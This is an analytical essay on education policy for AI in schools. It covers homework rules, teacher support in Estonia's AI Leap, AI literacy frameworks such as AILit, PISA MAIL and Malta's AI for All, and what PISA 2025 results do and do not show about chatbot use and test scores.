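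Rules about the student's own contribution last longer than rules about specific products. Greece's limit on how much of an assignment AI may produce applies to any tool, including ones that don't exist yet. But such general wording is vague and doesn't settle the outline question. Schools can get around this by keeping the general rule and having teachers state what it means for each essay they set. Those instructions, such as the ones for the Weimar essay, only have to last until students hand in their work.

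Enforcing the rules at home is a more serious difficulty. Goryachev reports that 59% of American teenagers who ran into a school block on AI finished the work on a personal device. Trying harder to catch them also causes problems. Ofgang (2026), in *3 Ways To Shift AI Mindset From Suspicion to Productivity*, covers a report by Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving that found suspicion over AI is feeding distrust in schools. Common Sense Media's *AI in education* similarly argues that bans leave the pressure on students unchanged and give them one more thing to hide.

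Teachers have never been able to enforce homework rules at home. They can't stop a parent from writing a student's essay, but it is still worth telling students that a parent shouldn't. Many students want to do the right thing but don't know what it is, and a clear rule about AI would help them even if nobody checked. Almost one in five pupils in the Oxford University Press study thought that merely asking AI for homework tips was cheating.

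Teachers' opinions also matter outside school. Hello Rayo's *Teenagers have mature views on AI in schoolwork but want more guidance* reports that, in the same study, teachers were the biggest influence on whether pupils used AI for schoolwork, and more than a third of pupils said they would be more likely to use it for homework if a teacher told them it was appropriate. This supports the reply only in part, because students find it easier to accept permission than to obey a prohibition, and the pupils were predicting their own behaviour. Yvette Renteria, Common Sense Media's chief programme officer, doubts that rules achieve anything alone and says "none of it matters unless you have conversations around them".

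Questioning students about their essays avoids most of the enforcement problem, because it takes place in class and works the same way whatever they used at home. A teacher who questioned five of the 25 students at random would need 25 minutes per essay instead of two hours. Over six essays a year, about three in four students would be questioned at least once, and all of them would have to prepare each time because any of them might be picked.

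## Support for teachers

Teachers need time to demonstrate a chatbot, redesign an essay assignment and question students about their essays, and some of these tasks require skills that many teachers have had no chance to learn. OpenAI addresses both problems in its second priority for governments, putting educators in the lead.

### What support consists of

OpenAI uses "support" to mean named leads, protected time and continuing training. Park notes that OpenAI's example is Estonia, where teachers meet in groups at their own schools to try out lessons and compare results.

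A named AI lead gives teachers someone to ask. A history teacher who isn't sure whether using a chatbot's outline for an essay breaks the rules could get an answer the same afternoon, and a colleague with the same question would get the same answer. The lead needs time set aside for this, or the job becomes an extra duty for whichever staff member is most interested in computers.

Protected time means hours in the timetable that a school can't fill with cover lessons or meetings. It is probably the most expensive part. Estonia's AI Leap had about 4,900 teachers in its first year, so one protected hour a week for each would total 4,900 hours, or the work of 140 people on a 35-hour week. If schools hired replacements at, say, €30,000 a year each, they would pay €4.2 million a year. The entire budget for the pilot year was €4 million, according to *AI Leap*, a case study by Apolitical, a network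 for public servants. A minister can spend that much on software and courses and still leave teachers no time to use what they have learned.

The argument for continuing training is that the effects of a single course don't last. Ivo Visak, then AI Leap's chief executive, told Thian in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that what teachers learn in top-down training disappears soon after they return to the classroom. He prefers teachers to learn from each other. For example, a history teacher might tell the group that a third of the class asked the chatbot for a new paragraph instead of criticism. A colleague might suggest collecting handwritten drafts first, and both could try it the following week. But a group can only share what its members know. If none of them understands why chatbots invent sources, they may pass on each other's bad habits, so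 they still need some outside teaching.

### Whether better AI makes teachers matter more

OpenAI argues that the role of teachers becomes "more important, not less" as AI becomes more capable, because their expertise, judgement and ability to guide learning remain essential. According to Park, OpenAI also holds that teachers should decide where to use AI because they know their students, subjects and classrooms best. These reasons don't fully support the claim that teachers become more important, since if their judgement remains essential, they matter as much as they did before.

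Piret Oppi, who heads AI Leap's programme, makes a better argument in *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* ("In the age of AI, no teacher may be left alone"), published in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht in 2026. AI can produce correct work while doing the thinking that the student needed to do. A teacher who looks only at the answer can't tell whether the student understood the problem, weighed other solutions or checked any sources. Oppi therefore wants teachers to also see the student's questions, decisions, doubts and corrections along the way. As chatbots improve, teachers can learn less from a finished essay, and schools depend more on someone who knows the student well enough to find out the rest.

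That works for assessment but less well for explanation. A chatbot that can explain quadratic equations at ten in the evening does part of a maths teacher's job, and a better chatbot does more of it. Teachers could easily become more important for assessment and less important for explanation.

OpenAI's claim is testable if "important" means the difference that a good teacher makes to what students learn. Researchers could measure that difference with a weaker AI model and again with a stronger one. Suppose that with the weaker model, students of experienced teachers scored 70 on an unaided test and students of new teachers scored 60. If the scores were 75 and 72 with the stronger model, both groups would have gained, but the gap between them would have shrunk from 10 points to 3, which would count against the claim. If the gap had instead widened to 15 points, the result would support the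 claim.

The limited evidence available leans slightly against OpenAI's position. Careers News' *Generative AI and Schools requirements* describes a result from the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026*. When tutors with little experience used AI support, their students' pass rate rose by 9 percentage points, while more experienced tutors gained less. AI seems to have made up for some of the missing experience. However, a tutor's work is narrower than a teacher's, and the AI in this example assisted tutors rather than replacing them.

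The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) also notes concerns that extensive use of AI for marking, feedback or lesson planning could erode teachers' professional skills. For example, a history teacher who no longer reads first drafts will gradually lose track of how the class argues, and will then be less prepared to question a student about an essay. This is a reason to be careful about which tasks teachers hand over to AI, especially those that save the most time.

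### Who runs AI Leap and how it supports teachers

AI Leap takes its name from Tiger Leap, the programme that put computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s. The president's digital advisory board, the education ministry and technology entrepreneurs, including founders of Skype and Wise, helped start it, according to Eurydice, the EU's information network on education systems. A foundation created in spring 2025 runs the programme. According to slides by Visak (2026), the ministry is responsible for policy and infrastructure, companies provide know-how, and universities develop the programme and study its effects. Head teachers manage the changes in their schools and support their staff.

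The ministry and private donors each pay half of the budget. According to Ülemiste City, a business district in Tallinn whose owner gave €3,700, the state matches every private euro and keeps paying only while the private sector contributes its share. Donors therefore have more influence than their half suggests. If they lost interest, the state's money could stop too, which makes the arrangement an awkward way to fund teacher training over many years.

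In 2025/26 the programme covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and about 4,900 teachers. *For Whom and When?*, an earlier AI Leap plan, put the number of teachers at 4,700, and OpenAI reported in May that ChatGPT Edu had reached 4,600 teachers.

Teachers received premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025. Students had to wait until late January 2026 for the learning app that AI Leap built with OpenAI and the University of Tartu. The delay gave teachers several months to prepare, but it was partly due to the law. Apolitical explains that schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until parliament changed the law in December.

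Euronews (2026) reports that principals are responsible for putting the programme into practice, involving teachers and getting results, while nine regional managers in seven regions arrange seminars and meetings between schools. AI Leap also trained two lead teachers in every school to run its learning community, where colleagues work out how to use AI in their subjects. There are about 308 lead teachers, or one for every 16 teachers in the programme. An online community lets teachers share materials with people outside their own school. The foundation also trained school leaders, and Apolitical reports that about 90% of them had attended before 2026.

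Visak calls the learning communities a "big equaliser" because a teacher's skill with AI no longer depends on being good with technology. But in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), a participant in AI Leap's student programme reports wide differences between schools, after visiting five upper secondary schools between February and April and interviewing 22 students and 11 teachers. These differences were the participant's biggest surprise. In some of the schools, people couldn't even create an account or change a password. Five of 154 schools are too few to show how common this is. But the accounts had been available to teachers for at least six months by then, so some schools had plainly had too little help with the basics.

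Those schools now have to share the foundation's attention with many more, because AI Leap is expanding to vocational schools in 2026/27. In September, in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), Visak said that planning with vocational schools had begun in the spring and that, as far as Visak knew, every one of them had asked to join. Some of their heads had been good-naturedly annoyed at having to wait. Their interest is a good sign, although a head can sign up a school much faster than its teachers can find time for another project.

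The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* set out the original plan for this stage, which was to add 38,000 students, including new tenth-graders, and 2,000 teachers. That is 19 new students for each new teacher, compared with about four students per teacher in the first year. The comparison exaggerates the strain on teachers, because many of the new tenth-graders have teachers who are already in the programme, but the plan still added students much faster than it added trained teachers.

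### What the first-year survey found

AI Leap surveyed teachers at the end of its first year, and OpenAI uses the results in its report. Of 828 respondents, 794 (96%) used AI at work. The 723 who estimated their time savings reported an average of 1.8 hours a week. Oppi writes that 95% of nearly 800 teachers used AI, presumably citing the same survey with a slightly different count. Most used ChatGPT, and a third also used Gemini.

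If AI Leap sent the questionnaire to all 4,900 teachers, only about 17% answered. Teachers who like AI have more reason to fill in a survey from an AI programme, and those who tried it once and gave up may not have opened the email. The programme's account records also suggest that enthusiasm was less widespread than the 96% implies. Apolitical reports that 71% of teachers had activated their premium accounts by March 2026, up from 59% in December. The other 29% may have used free chatbots, so both figures could be right, but teachers who hadn't taken up a free subscription after seven months probably weren't saving many hours with AI.

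Apolitical's count of weekly users needs more caution. It rose from 1,456 to 3,523 over the same months, but only about 3,480 teachers (71% of 4,900) had ever activated an account. Nearly all of them would need to have used their accounts every week. More probably, some teachers were counted twice, once for ChatGPT and once for Gemini.

The effect of the missing teachers on the time saved depends on what they would have answered. The table shows some possibilities.

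| Who the average covers | Assumption about the others | Time saved per teacher per week |
|---|---|---|
| The 723 who gave an estimate | None needed | 1.8 hours |
| All 828 respondents | The other 105 saved nothing | 1.6 hours |
| All 4,900 teachers | Non-respondents saved half as much as respondents | About 55 minutes |
| All 4,900 teachers | Non-respondents saved nothing | About 16 minutes |

The last row is too pessimistic, because many of the teachers who didn't answer must have used AI. About an hour seems more reasonable, if the respondents' own estimates are correct.

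Teachers' estimates of the time AI saves them may not be accurate, because they have to compare their week with an imagined one without AI. They can easily remember that ChatGPT wrote a worksheet in a minute and forget the 15 minutes they spent correcting it. They may also count the full time it would have taken to write the worksheet themselves, even if without AI they would have reused last year's.

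Estonia's last thorough study of teachers' working time dates from 2016, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Miks on õpetajate tööaja ja -ülesannete uuringut vaja?* (2026), so there is no recent record to check the estimates against. The ministry now plans to spend €70,000 on a new study. In Õpetajate Leht's *Millele kulub tegelikult õpetaja tööaeg?* (2026), a teacher offers a diary of one ordinary September week as a free alternative. It begins at 8.30 on Monday, when the teacher prints worksheets, starts the computer and smartboard, and moves the desks so that students can sit in fours for the lesson at nine. AI might have written the worksheets, but it would have saved no time on the other tasks. If the ministry's researchers also record which tasks teachers do with AI, their study could show whether 1.8 hours is realistic.

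A saving of 1.8 hours a week looks possible but high. According to Careers News, the OECD's report cites a 31% cut in the time that secondary science teachers in England spent planning lessons and resources. At that rate, a teacher would need to spend almost six hours a week on planning to save 1.8 hours. Some do, and others could make up the difference by using AI for emails and marking.

Saving 1.8 hours would give the teacher almost enough time to interview every student in the class for five minutes about their Weimar essay. Even 55 minutes would be enough for ten or eleven students.

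Oppi warns that teachers who use AI often aren't necessarily ready to teach with it. Besides writing prompts, they need to understand how AI works, where its limits are and how it can support learning. They then have to change their assignments, feedback and marking, and Oppi thinks these changes are too big a job to leave to each teacher's private experiments. One of the 794 could use ChatGPT every day to write to parents without knowing how to set the Weimar essay. The warning carries some weight because Oppi runs the programme and could have presented the 95% as a success.

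The high figure also doesn't show that AI Leap persuaded teachers to use AI. Oppi cites an earlier Estonian study in which 47% of teachers had never used it at work in late 2024, so about half had already started without the programme. Use has risen elsewhere too. Euronews (2025) reports that in a 2024 OECD survey, an average of 32% of lower secondary teachers in the EU used AI, and that the share across Europe ranged from 14% in France to 52% in Albania. In a more recent survey, covered in Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*, 80% of UK teachers used it. AI Leap could help teachers use AI better, but a count of users can't measure that.

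### Slovakia, Kazakhstan and ThinkYoung's teachers

OpenAI's figures from two other partner countries look more impressive than Estonia's. In Slovakia, more than nine in ten university educators reported higher productivity and saving around five hours a week. In Kazakhstan, more than 84,000 educators had completed AI training by May, and nine in ten of those surveyed found ChatGPT Edu useful for their work.

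| | Estonia | Slovakia | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Upper secondary teachers | University educators | Educators in a national programme |
| What they reported | Hours saved | Productivity and hours saved | Usefulness for work |
| Result | 1.8 hours a week | About 5 hours a week | 9 in 10 find it useful |
| Number of respondents | 828 | OpenAI gives none | OpenAI gives none |

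The Slovak figure is nearly three times the Estonian one, but the two can't be used to compare how well the programmes work because university lecturers and schoolteachers do different jobs. Lecturers spend much of their week writing, and ChatGPT can help with a reading list, a grant application or a reference. An Estonian teacher with 20 lessons a week is in front of a class for most of the day and has fewer hours that AI could shorten. The Slovak average of five hours may also include only those who felt more productive. The number of respondents isn't given, so the average could come from a small group of enthusiasts rather than a broad sample of lecturers.

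The Kazakh result can't go on the same scale, because a tool can be useful without saving time. In the first month, 44,000 teachers sent 1.5 million prompts. That is about 34 each, or between one and two per working day, and a teacher could easily find ChatGPT useful at that rate. The 84,000 figure for the training counts people who finished it. OpenAI would need to test them, or watch some of their lessons, to find out what they learned.

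To compare the countries properly, researchers would have to ask similar teachers the same questions and have them keep a diary of their hours before and after getting the tool. An even better method would be to give the tool to randomly chosen schools a term later than the others and compare the two groups during that term. Countries that introduce AI in stages could do this at little extra cost.

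ThinkYoung gave the same questionnaire to 600 teachers in 12 countries, including Estonia. However, accounts of its research have focused on the students, and OpenAI's headline uses only the students' answers. The most useful finding from the teachers would be how many have shown a class how to use AI for homework. If most say they have, while only 47% of students say anyone has shown them, then many students aren't absorbing the lessons. If few teachers say they have, OpenAI has a stronger case for training them.

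### Extra work, tired teachers and the unions

This support also gives teachers more to do. They have to learn the tools, attend the group, rewrite assignments and deal with students who have broken the new rules. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which analysed the programme's risks for AI Leap, warned that the student app may add to teachers' perceived workload and change fatigue, the weariness caused by repeated reforms. Tired teachers would be less able to make the changes that the programme depends on.

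British teachers' experience suggests that the time AI saves tends not to shorten their working hours. In a survey of 1,033 teachers covered by Government Technology, 51% of those using AI said it had eased their workload, but only 35% worked fewer hours, while 55% worked the same hours as before and 4% worked more. Most spent the time AI had saved on other work. The pattern is similar in Singapore, where three in four teachers use AI but teachers work 47.3 hours a week, slightly more than six years ago, according to Chan's *How do we know AI is making a difference for teachers*. They might have worked even longer without AI, since hours depend on many other things.

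Unchanged hours aren't necessarily a failure, since a teacher who spends less time on worksheets and more on talking to students about their essays probably teaches better. But a ministry that promises teachers a lighter week should expect them to be disappointed if their hours don't fall. It could avoid some of that disappointment by dropping an existing duty for each new one, for example by replacing a set of written reports with the essay interviews.

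*A Strong and Safe Start with AI* (2025) describes OpenAI's partnership with the American Federation of Teachers to explore responsible classroom uses and produce guidance led by teachers. The federation also took money from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic for a $23 million training academy that it announced in July 2025. The National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, adopted a policy in 2024 that students and educators must remain at the centre of education. The unions and OpenAI describe the teacher's role in similar terms, but their interests differ more over staffing and pay. An American union's agreement with OpenAI also doesn't bind teachers in Tallinn or Bratislava.

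OpenAI reports that a team at Slovakia's education ministry used its AI agents to draft new professional standards for teachers in hours instead of months. A faster draft is welcome, but a ministry that puts educators in the lead still has to consult the teachers who must meet the standards, and give them time to read the draft and object.

Union negotiators also have good reason to ask who will get the 1.8 hours saved. That is about 5% of a 35-hour week, so in theory a school with 40 teachers could manage with two fewer. Teachers who expect a ministry to reason this way have an incentive to report no saving. A government that wants honest answers could promise in advance, preferably in the collective agreement, that teachers will keep any time they save.

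## AI literacy

OpenAI's fourth priority for governments is to teach students enough about AI to judge for themselves whether a chatbot is right. Students working on an essay late in the evening usually have no teacher to ask.

The basics of AI literacy are understanding AI systems and being able to judge and use their output. The abstract of the OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* adds ethical and creative use. The longer definition in the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* also includes "future-ready attitudes", which are harder to test than a skill such as showing that a source is fake.

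Skill with one product, such as knowing where to find ChatGPT's study mode or how to upload a chapter, is much narrower than AI literacy. Much of that skill loses its value if the school switches to Gemini. AI literacy should remain useful after the switch, because the two chatbots generate text in similar ways and make similar mistakes. General digital skill includes managing files, protecting passwords and searching a library catalogue, and the Commission has a separate framework for it, DigComp 3.0. Critical thinking is broader still, since it applies as much to a politician's speech as to a chatbot's answer.

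Using AI a lot doesn't make a student AI-literate. Rostan, in *Your AILit Framework is Here!*, quotes the Commission and OECD's framework as stating that interacting with AI tools neither requires nor develops the abilities it describes. ThinkYoung's 79% figure therefore doesn't measure how many students have those abilities.

### The European framework and PISA 2029

The Commission and the OECD published the final AI Literacy Framework, known as AILit, on 18 June 2026. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries had commented on the draft of May 2025, according to Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*. The AILit Framework consists of 19 competences in four domains:

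- Engage with AI (seven competences): recognise AI, describe accurately what it does, judge its output, and consider its biases, ethics and energy use.
- Create with AI (four): develop ideas with it, get useful feedback from it, and respect other people's work.
- Manage AI (four): decide whether a task needs AI at all, and divide the work between person and machine.
- Shape AI (four): investigate how people design AI systems, test them and propose improvements.

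Each competence has three levels. When learning to judge AI output, beginners compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught. Intermediate students check AI recommendations for restaurants in their home town. Advanced students check several AI interpretations of a historical event against reliable sources and argue for the one they would put in a report, which is close to what the Weimar essay requires.

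Rowe explains that the final version puts more weight on deciding when not to use AI, and that refusing can be an informed choice. In one exercise, the teacher calls out everyday tasks and students walk to a corner labelled "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure". They defend their choice, and can change corners if a classmate persuades them.

PISA will test some AI literacy skills in its 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) assessment. *Shaping Future Success* (Piacentini, 2025) describes an hour of tasks followed by a short questionnaire. In one possible task, students identify media made or altered with AI and explain how they can tell. The test won't cover training data and design decisions, which are hard to assess on this scale, so it will leave out much of the Shape AI domain.

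MAIL also has its own draft framework, *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026). It combines media literacy with AI literacy because AI now produces much of what students see and selects what reaches them. Combining them is reasonable, but it will make the scores harder to interpret. Finland, which the draft cites for teaching media literacy in its curriculum, could score well without having taught much about AI. Reporting results for the AI tasks separately would help.

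### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its own Teen AI Literacy Blueprint in November 2025. The aim, which it defines in one sentence, is for students to be able to interpret AI output critically, use AI effectively and reduce its risks. The rest is recommendations to schools, families, communities and companies, so it can't replace AILit as a list of what students should learn, but the two overlap enough to compare.

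| | AILit | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Judging output | A competence with three levels | History classes compare primary sources with an AI summary |
| Deciding whether to use AI | A competence, with refusal as a valid choice | Teachers learn to identify tasks unsuited to automation |
| How AI systems work | Part of the framework for all students | More maths for all, and a specialist course with programming |
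| Subject knowledge | Exercises set within school subjects | A recommendation of its own, from history to science |
| Equipment | Some activities need no AI tools | Fast internet and up-to-date devices are prerequisites |

OpenAI is stronger on subject knowledge. It wants schools to protect rigorous teaching of history, civics, maths, science and literature, so that students can check AI output against what they know. But it also uses the blueprint to recommend cheaper AI tools for schools and faster purchasing, which would not necessarily make students more AI-literate.

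### A fluent answer with an invented source

A student might ask a chatbot for a historian who blames the constitution for the collapse of the Weimar Republic. The chatbot might write three fluent paragraphs and cite page 212 of a nonexistent 1931 book on how emergency decrees made Hitler chancellor.

A student with good product skills might turn on web search or ask for a link. That could expose the problem, but only if the student already has a reason to look. The link might also lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim.

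AI literacy gives the student a reason to look the book up. The student knows that a chatbot generates likely text and can produce a convincing author, title and page number without taking them from a real book. A detail as precise as "page 212" doesn't show that the page exists, and asking the same chatbot whether the book is real isn't much of a check. So the student searches a library catalogue, which takes ordinary digital skill, and doesn't find the book.

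A student who knows that Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 might not need the catalogue to see that a book from 1931 couldn't have explained how it happened.

Small changes to the example change which of these abilities matters most. If the chatbot had dated the book to 1974, few 15-year-olds would know enough to be suspicious, and searching the catalogue would be the best defence. If the book were real but argued the opposite, finding it in the catalogue would only reassure the student, who would have to read the book or know the debate to notice the error. As chatbots improve, invented sources should become rarer, and the habit of checking will be harder to keep after looking up 20 books that all turned out to be real.

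Hendrick, in *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?*, argues that AI literacy has no content of its own. Understanding how AI works takes maths and computer science, judging an answer takes knowledge of its subject, and schools already know how to teach all of these. Hendrick relies on the psychologist Dan Willingham's argument that thinking critically about something depends on knowing about it. Hendrick was criticising the 2025 draft, but the final definition keeps "future-ready attitudes", the phrase Hendrick found most revealing.

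The Weimar example supports most of this argument. But a good historian who had never used a chatbot could still be fooled by an invented citation, because knowing that a precise citation may be invented is not knowledge of history. Hendrick also wants students to understand how training data shapes output and what AI systems can't do, so the disagreement is partly about the name. AI literacy seems to have real but limited content. A school could teach the core in a few lessons, though students need years to learn the subject knowledge that makes it useful.

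### Access and literacy together

Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* relays OpenAI's advice to pair access to AI with AI literacy. Part of that advice, that students with access need literacy, is hard to dispute when so many already use chatbots without having been shown how.

The case for the other claim, that students need access to become literate, is weaker. Rowe points out that AILit includes activities for classrooms without AI tools. In one, a student plays a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed rules, and the class watches what happens when a picture doesn't fit. A history teacher could print the answer with the invented book and ask the class to find the problem. Using a real chatbot also lets students see how the answers change with the question, but one chatbot on the classroom screen may be enough for that. "Together" is good advice for a government that has already decided to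 give students accounts, but it doesn't justify that decision.

OpenAI's example is Malta's AI for All programme (which OpenAI writes as "AIforAll"). The government announced it with OpenAI on 16 May 2026. In *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus access to its citizens*, Min (2026) calls it OpenAI's first partnership with a national government to give residents the paid version of ChatGPT for free.

The programme begins with a course that takes about two hours, which people can complete at their own pace in Maltese or English. Smith reports in *Malta launches national AI literacy programme in partnership with Microsoft and OpenAI* that the course is free to all residents aged 14 and over and requires no technical knowledge. Applicants need to be registered with Malta's online identity system. According to OpenAI, the University of Malta developed the course, which covers what AI is, what it can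 and cannot do, and how to use it responsibly at home and at work.

Expatax's *Malta Offers Eligible Residents a Free Year of ChatGPT Plus*, a guide on a local adviser's website, lists three core modules: the fundamentals of AI, AI for everyday life and AI for learning. Those who finish receive a certificate, and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority emails them a code for a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal with Copilot. They can also take industry-specific tracks, according to the Government of Malta (2026).

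Requiring people to take the course before they get the free subscription is a sensible way to reach those who would never sign up for a lesson on AI, but some will click through it as fast as they can to get the code. Offering a choice of two products makes the programme less dependent on OpenAI, though both companies can hope that people will start paying when the free year ends.

Malta's course is a less obvious model for schools. A 14-year-old can take it, but at home and without a teacher, and two hours leave little time to practise on schoolwork. Take-up would show adoption in any case, and many people with a certificate might still fail to notice that the Weimar book was invented.

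### Whether literacy teaching changes what students do

A student can correctly answer a quiz question about sources invented by AI and still cite one in an essay. OpenAI's argument depends on whether students apply what they know in their work, which surveys can't measure well.

Common Sense Media found that only 27% of the American teenagers it surveyed had a teacher who had talked to them about using AI safely. It presents this as a sign that few are learning AI literacy, but a talk about safety might cover privacy without mentioning that AI can invent sources. Comparing those 27% with the rest wouldn't show what effect the talks had. Similarly, Britebound found a link between teachers' encouragement and using AI to learn, but this doesn't show what effect the encouragement has.

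O'Byrne, writing on a personal website, refers to research in which people who understand AI better are also more confident, less anxious and more thoughtful about adopting it. This too is a correlation, and confidence could be a disadvantage, because a student who feels sure they can spot a fake may check fewer sources than a nervous one. Bocconi's trial with OpenAI did assign training at random, but the training was in causal reasoning, which is closer to critical thinking than to AI literacy.

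None of these findings shows that teaching AI literacy makes students check AI's answers more or hand over less of their work to it. Malta could test this well at little cost because its course is online. A random half of new applicants could start at once while the others waited a month. At the end of the month, before anyone received a subscription, everyone would write a short piece using a chatbot's answer that contained one invented source, without being told about it. If 30% of the waiting group caught it, the test would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% in the group that started at once. The researchers would have to count everyone who had signed up, including those who dropped out, because counting only the more diligent students who finished would make the course look more effective than it was.

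Repeating the test six months later would matter even more. Two hours of teaching could easily make people careful for a week.

### Who designs the course, and who is responsible

OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people learn about AI, since it benefits when students use ChatGPT for more tasks rather than deciding that an essay doesn't need it. Some of its own material suggests that it favors wider use. OpenAI writes that a third of college-aged Americans use ChatGPT regularly but few use it to its full potential, a standard by which a student who writes the Weimar essay unaided is falling behind.

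OpenAI's certifications also focus mainly on using AI. In January, it offered education ministries certifications based on ChatGPT, to give teachers and students practical skills in line with national workforce priorities. OpenAI said the certifications would show employers that people can use AI effectively at work. On 16 November, it announced a £1 million donation to the King's Trust, a British youth charity, to help up to 25,000 young people build AI skills for work. OpenAI gives priority to those without a job or a place in education or training. Practical skill may well be the right place for a job seeker to start, but it is different from AI literacy.

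In *Are you AI literate?*, Steinbrueck raises a similar concern about literacy frameworks in general. Steinbrueck asks whether people accept the AI industry's account of its own technology, and argues that saying no to AI is always legitimate. AILit also has industry connections. CodeAI, the American non-profit formerly called Code.org, coordinated the project, helped draft the framework, and has a partnership with OpenAI.

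An AI literacy course can still teach judgement when a company is involved. In CodeAI's *Partnering with OpenAI to Prepare the First AI Generation*, chief executive Karim Meghji says he wants every student to be able to catch AI's mistakes "and know when to stop trusting it". AILit treats declining to use AI as a competent choice, despite CodeAI's role, and a university wrote Malta's course. These are good signs, but a ministry can check for itself by reading the exam. If "don't use AI for this" is never the right answer, the certificate is for skill in using the product. A ministry could also let OpenAI teach the course and have someone else write the exam.

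The other objection is that teaching AI literacy can shift blame from companies to students. If schools teach students to catch invented sources, a student who misses one looks careless, and the company whose chatbot invented it has less reason to fix the problem. O'Byrne argues that the problem lies less with people than with systems that fail them through poor design, opaque algorithms and pressure to adopt tools without support. A 13-year-old would find it particularly hard to make up for any of these.

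OpenAI accepts part of this. Its *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) states that responsibility for safe access should not fall primarily on parents or young people, and that companies must build in safeguards by default. That passage is about safety and healthy development, though, and an invented book in a bibliography is a more ordinary failure.

Schools can teach AI literacy and still expect suppliers to improve their products. The objection is strongest where nobody reports the mistakes students find, because each class then has to catch them again. A ministry could require its supplier to accept error reports from schools, such as one from the student who found the invented Weimar book, and to publish how many errors it has fixed.

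## Independent learning: what AI does to students' knowledge

A student can catch every source a chatbot invents and still learn very little about the Weimar Republic, because the chatbot may have worked out the argument for them. OpenAI's case for wider access depends on what students know without the chatbot.

### One student's marks

Suppose a student usually gets about 62 out of 100 for history homework. For an essay on the Weimar Republic, the student uses a chatbot and gets 78. Two weeks later, the class answers a question on the same topic by hand, and the student gets 58.

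The essay is better, but the 78 is a mark for the combined work of the student and the chatbot. The drop to 58 on the test doesn't show that using the chatbot did harm, since tests are often harder than homework. To find the chatbot's effect, we have to compare the 58 with the mark the student would have got on the test after writing the essay alone. Using the chatbot lowered the test mark by 8 points if the student would otherwise have got 66, and raised it by 8 if the student would have got 50.

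Nobody can observe that missing mark, but researchers can estimate it by having a comparable group do the homework without AI and then giving both groups the same test, also without AI. Assigning students to the groups at random is the best way to make them comparable.

AI could lower the test mark by doing the thinking that builds memory. To explain why the republic collapsed, a student has to recall the causes, decide how they connect and notice which ones don't fit. That effort makes the material easier to remember later, and is the main reason for setting the essay. In *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, a report for Fortune, Hong (2026) quotes the OECD's comparison of learning with sport, which makes people fit only if they play it. In *PISA 2025*, Schleicher (2026) reports researchers' worry about "metacognitive laziness", in which students stop checking whether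 they understand.

AI could also raise the mark by making the student think more. It can ask why emergency decrees mattered, point out that an answer ignores the Depression, or set another question at the right level. Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* reports the OECD's finding that tools designed for learning can support more durable learning through guided questions, hints and prompts about strategy. A teacher with 25 students can't give each of them much of this help.

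A student could use the same chatbot in both ways in one evening. The average effect of AI on a class therefore depends on how many students use it each way, so the effect could easily differ between two schools with the same software.

### What PISA 2025 found

The OECD published the first results of PISA 2025 on 8 September 2026. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the test without a chatbot, so their scores are better evidence of what they know than homework marks are.

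The OECD also asked students how often they used AI chatbots for four kinds of schoolwork: summarising a text they had to read, doing preliminary research on a new topic, drafting texts for written assignments, and "to help me learn". *Student school life and beyond*, the OECD chapter that covers AI, reports that 14% of students across OECD countries said they never or almost never used it for any of these purposes. The remaining 86% is higher than ThinkYoung's 79%, but the OECD's last category covers almost anything a student might do with a chatbot. About one in five students used AI for schoolwork every day or almost every day.

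The results depend on what students used AI for.

| Use of AI | Compared with non-users | Differences among users |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising texts, preliminary research | Users scored lower | Moderate users did better than rare or daily users |
| Drafting written assignments | Users scored lower | Moderate users had a smaller advantage |
| "To help me learn" | Weekly users scored about the same | Rare and daily users scored lower |

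For the specific tasks, Schleicher puts the average gap between users and non-users at around 20 points in science, which the OECD treats as roughly a year of schooling. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) gives a wider gap between the extremes: 509 points for students who never or almost never drafted with AI and 481 for those who did so daily or almost daily.

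A "non-user" here is someone who doesn't use AI for a given task. A student who regularly asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis but never has it draft an essay is a non-user for drafting. The 20-point difference is therefore not between students who use AI and students who never use it.

The gap also varies between countries. Students who regularly drafted with AI scored 29 points lower in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 points higher in Macao. The gap would be unlikely to reverse like this if drafting with AI harmed every student equally. Either students in these places use AI differently, or different kinds of students use it.

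### Why the gap doesn't show that AI lowers scores

When comparing scores by frequency of AI use, the OECD adjusted for students' socio-economic status (their family's economic, social and cultural position), separately for each purpose of use. It did not adjust for how well students were doing before they started using AI, which would have been difficult because PISA tests each student only once.

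Family background can't explain why AI users score lower. The OECD found that frequent users tend to come from more advantaged families than non-users. Advantaged students usually score higher, so family background alone would lead us to expect higher scores from the users.

Earlier attainment could explain the 20-point gap. Suppose that AI has no effect, and that strong students score 530 and weak students score 430. If 60% of non-users and 40% of users are strong students, non-users average 490 and users average 470. This produces the whole gap, and it requires only that weaker students be somewhat more likely to ask a chatbot for help, which most teachers would probably expect.

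Among students who used AI "to help me learn", those who used it twice a month or less scored lower than those who used it every week. This also makes it less likely that each additional use does a little more harm, because the less frequent users should then have scored higher.

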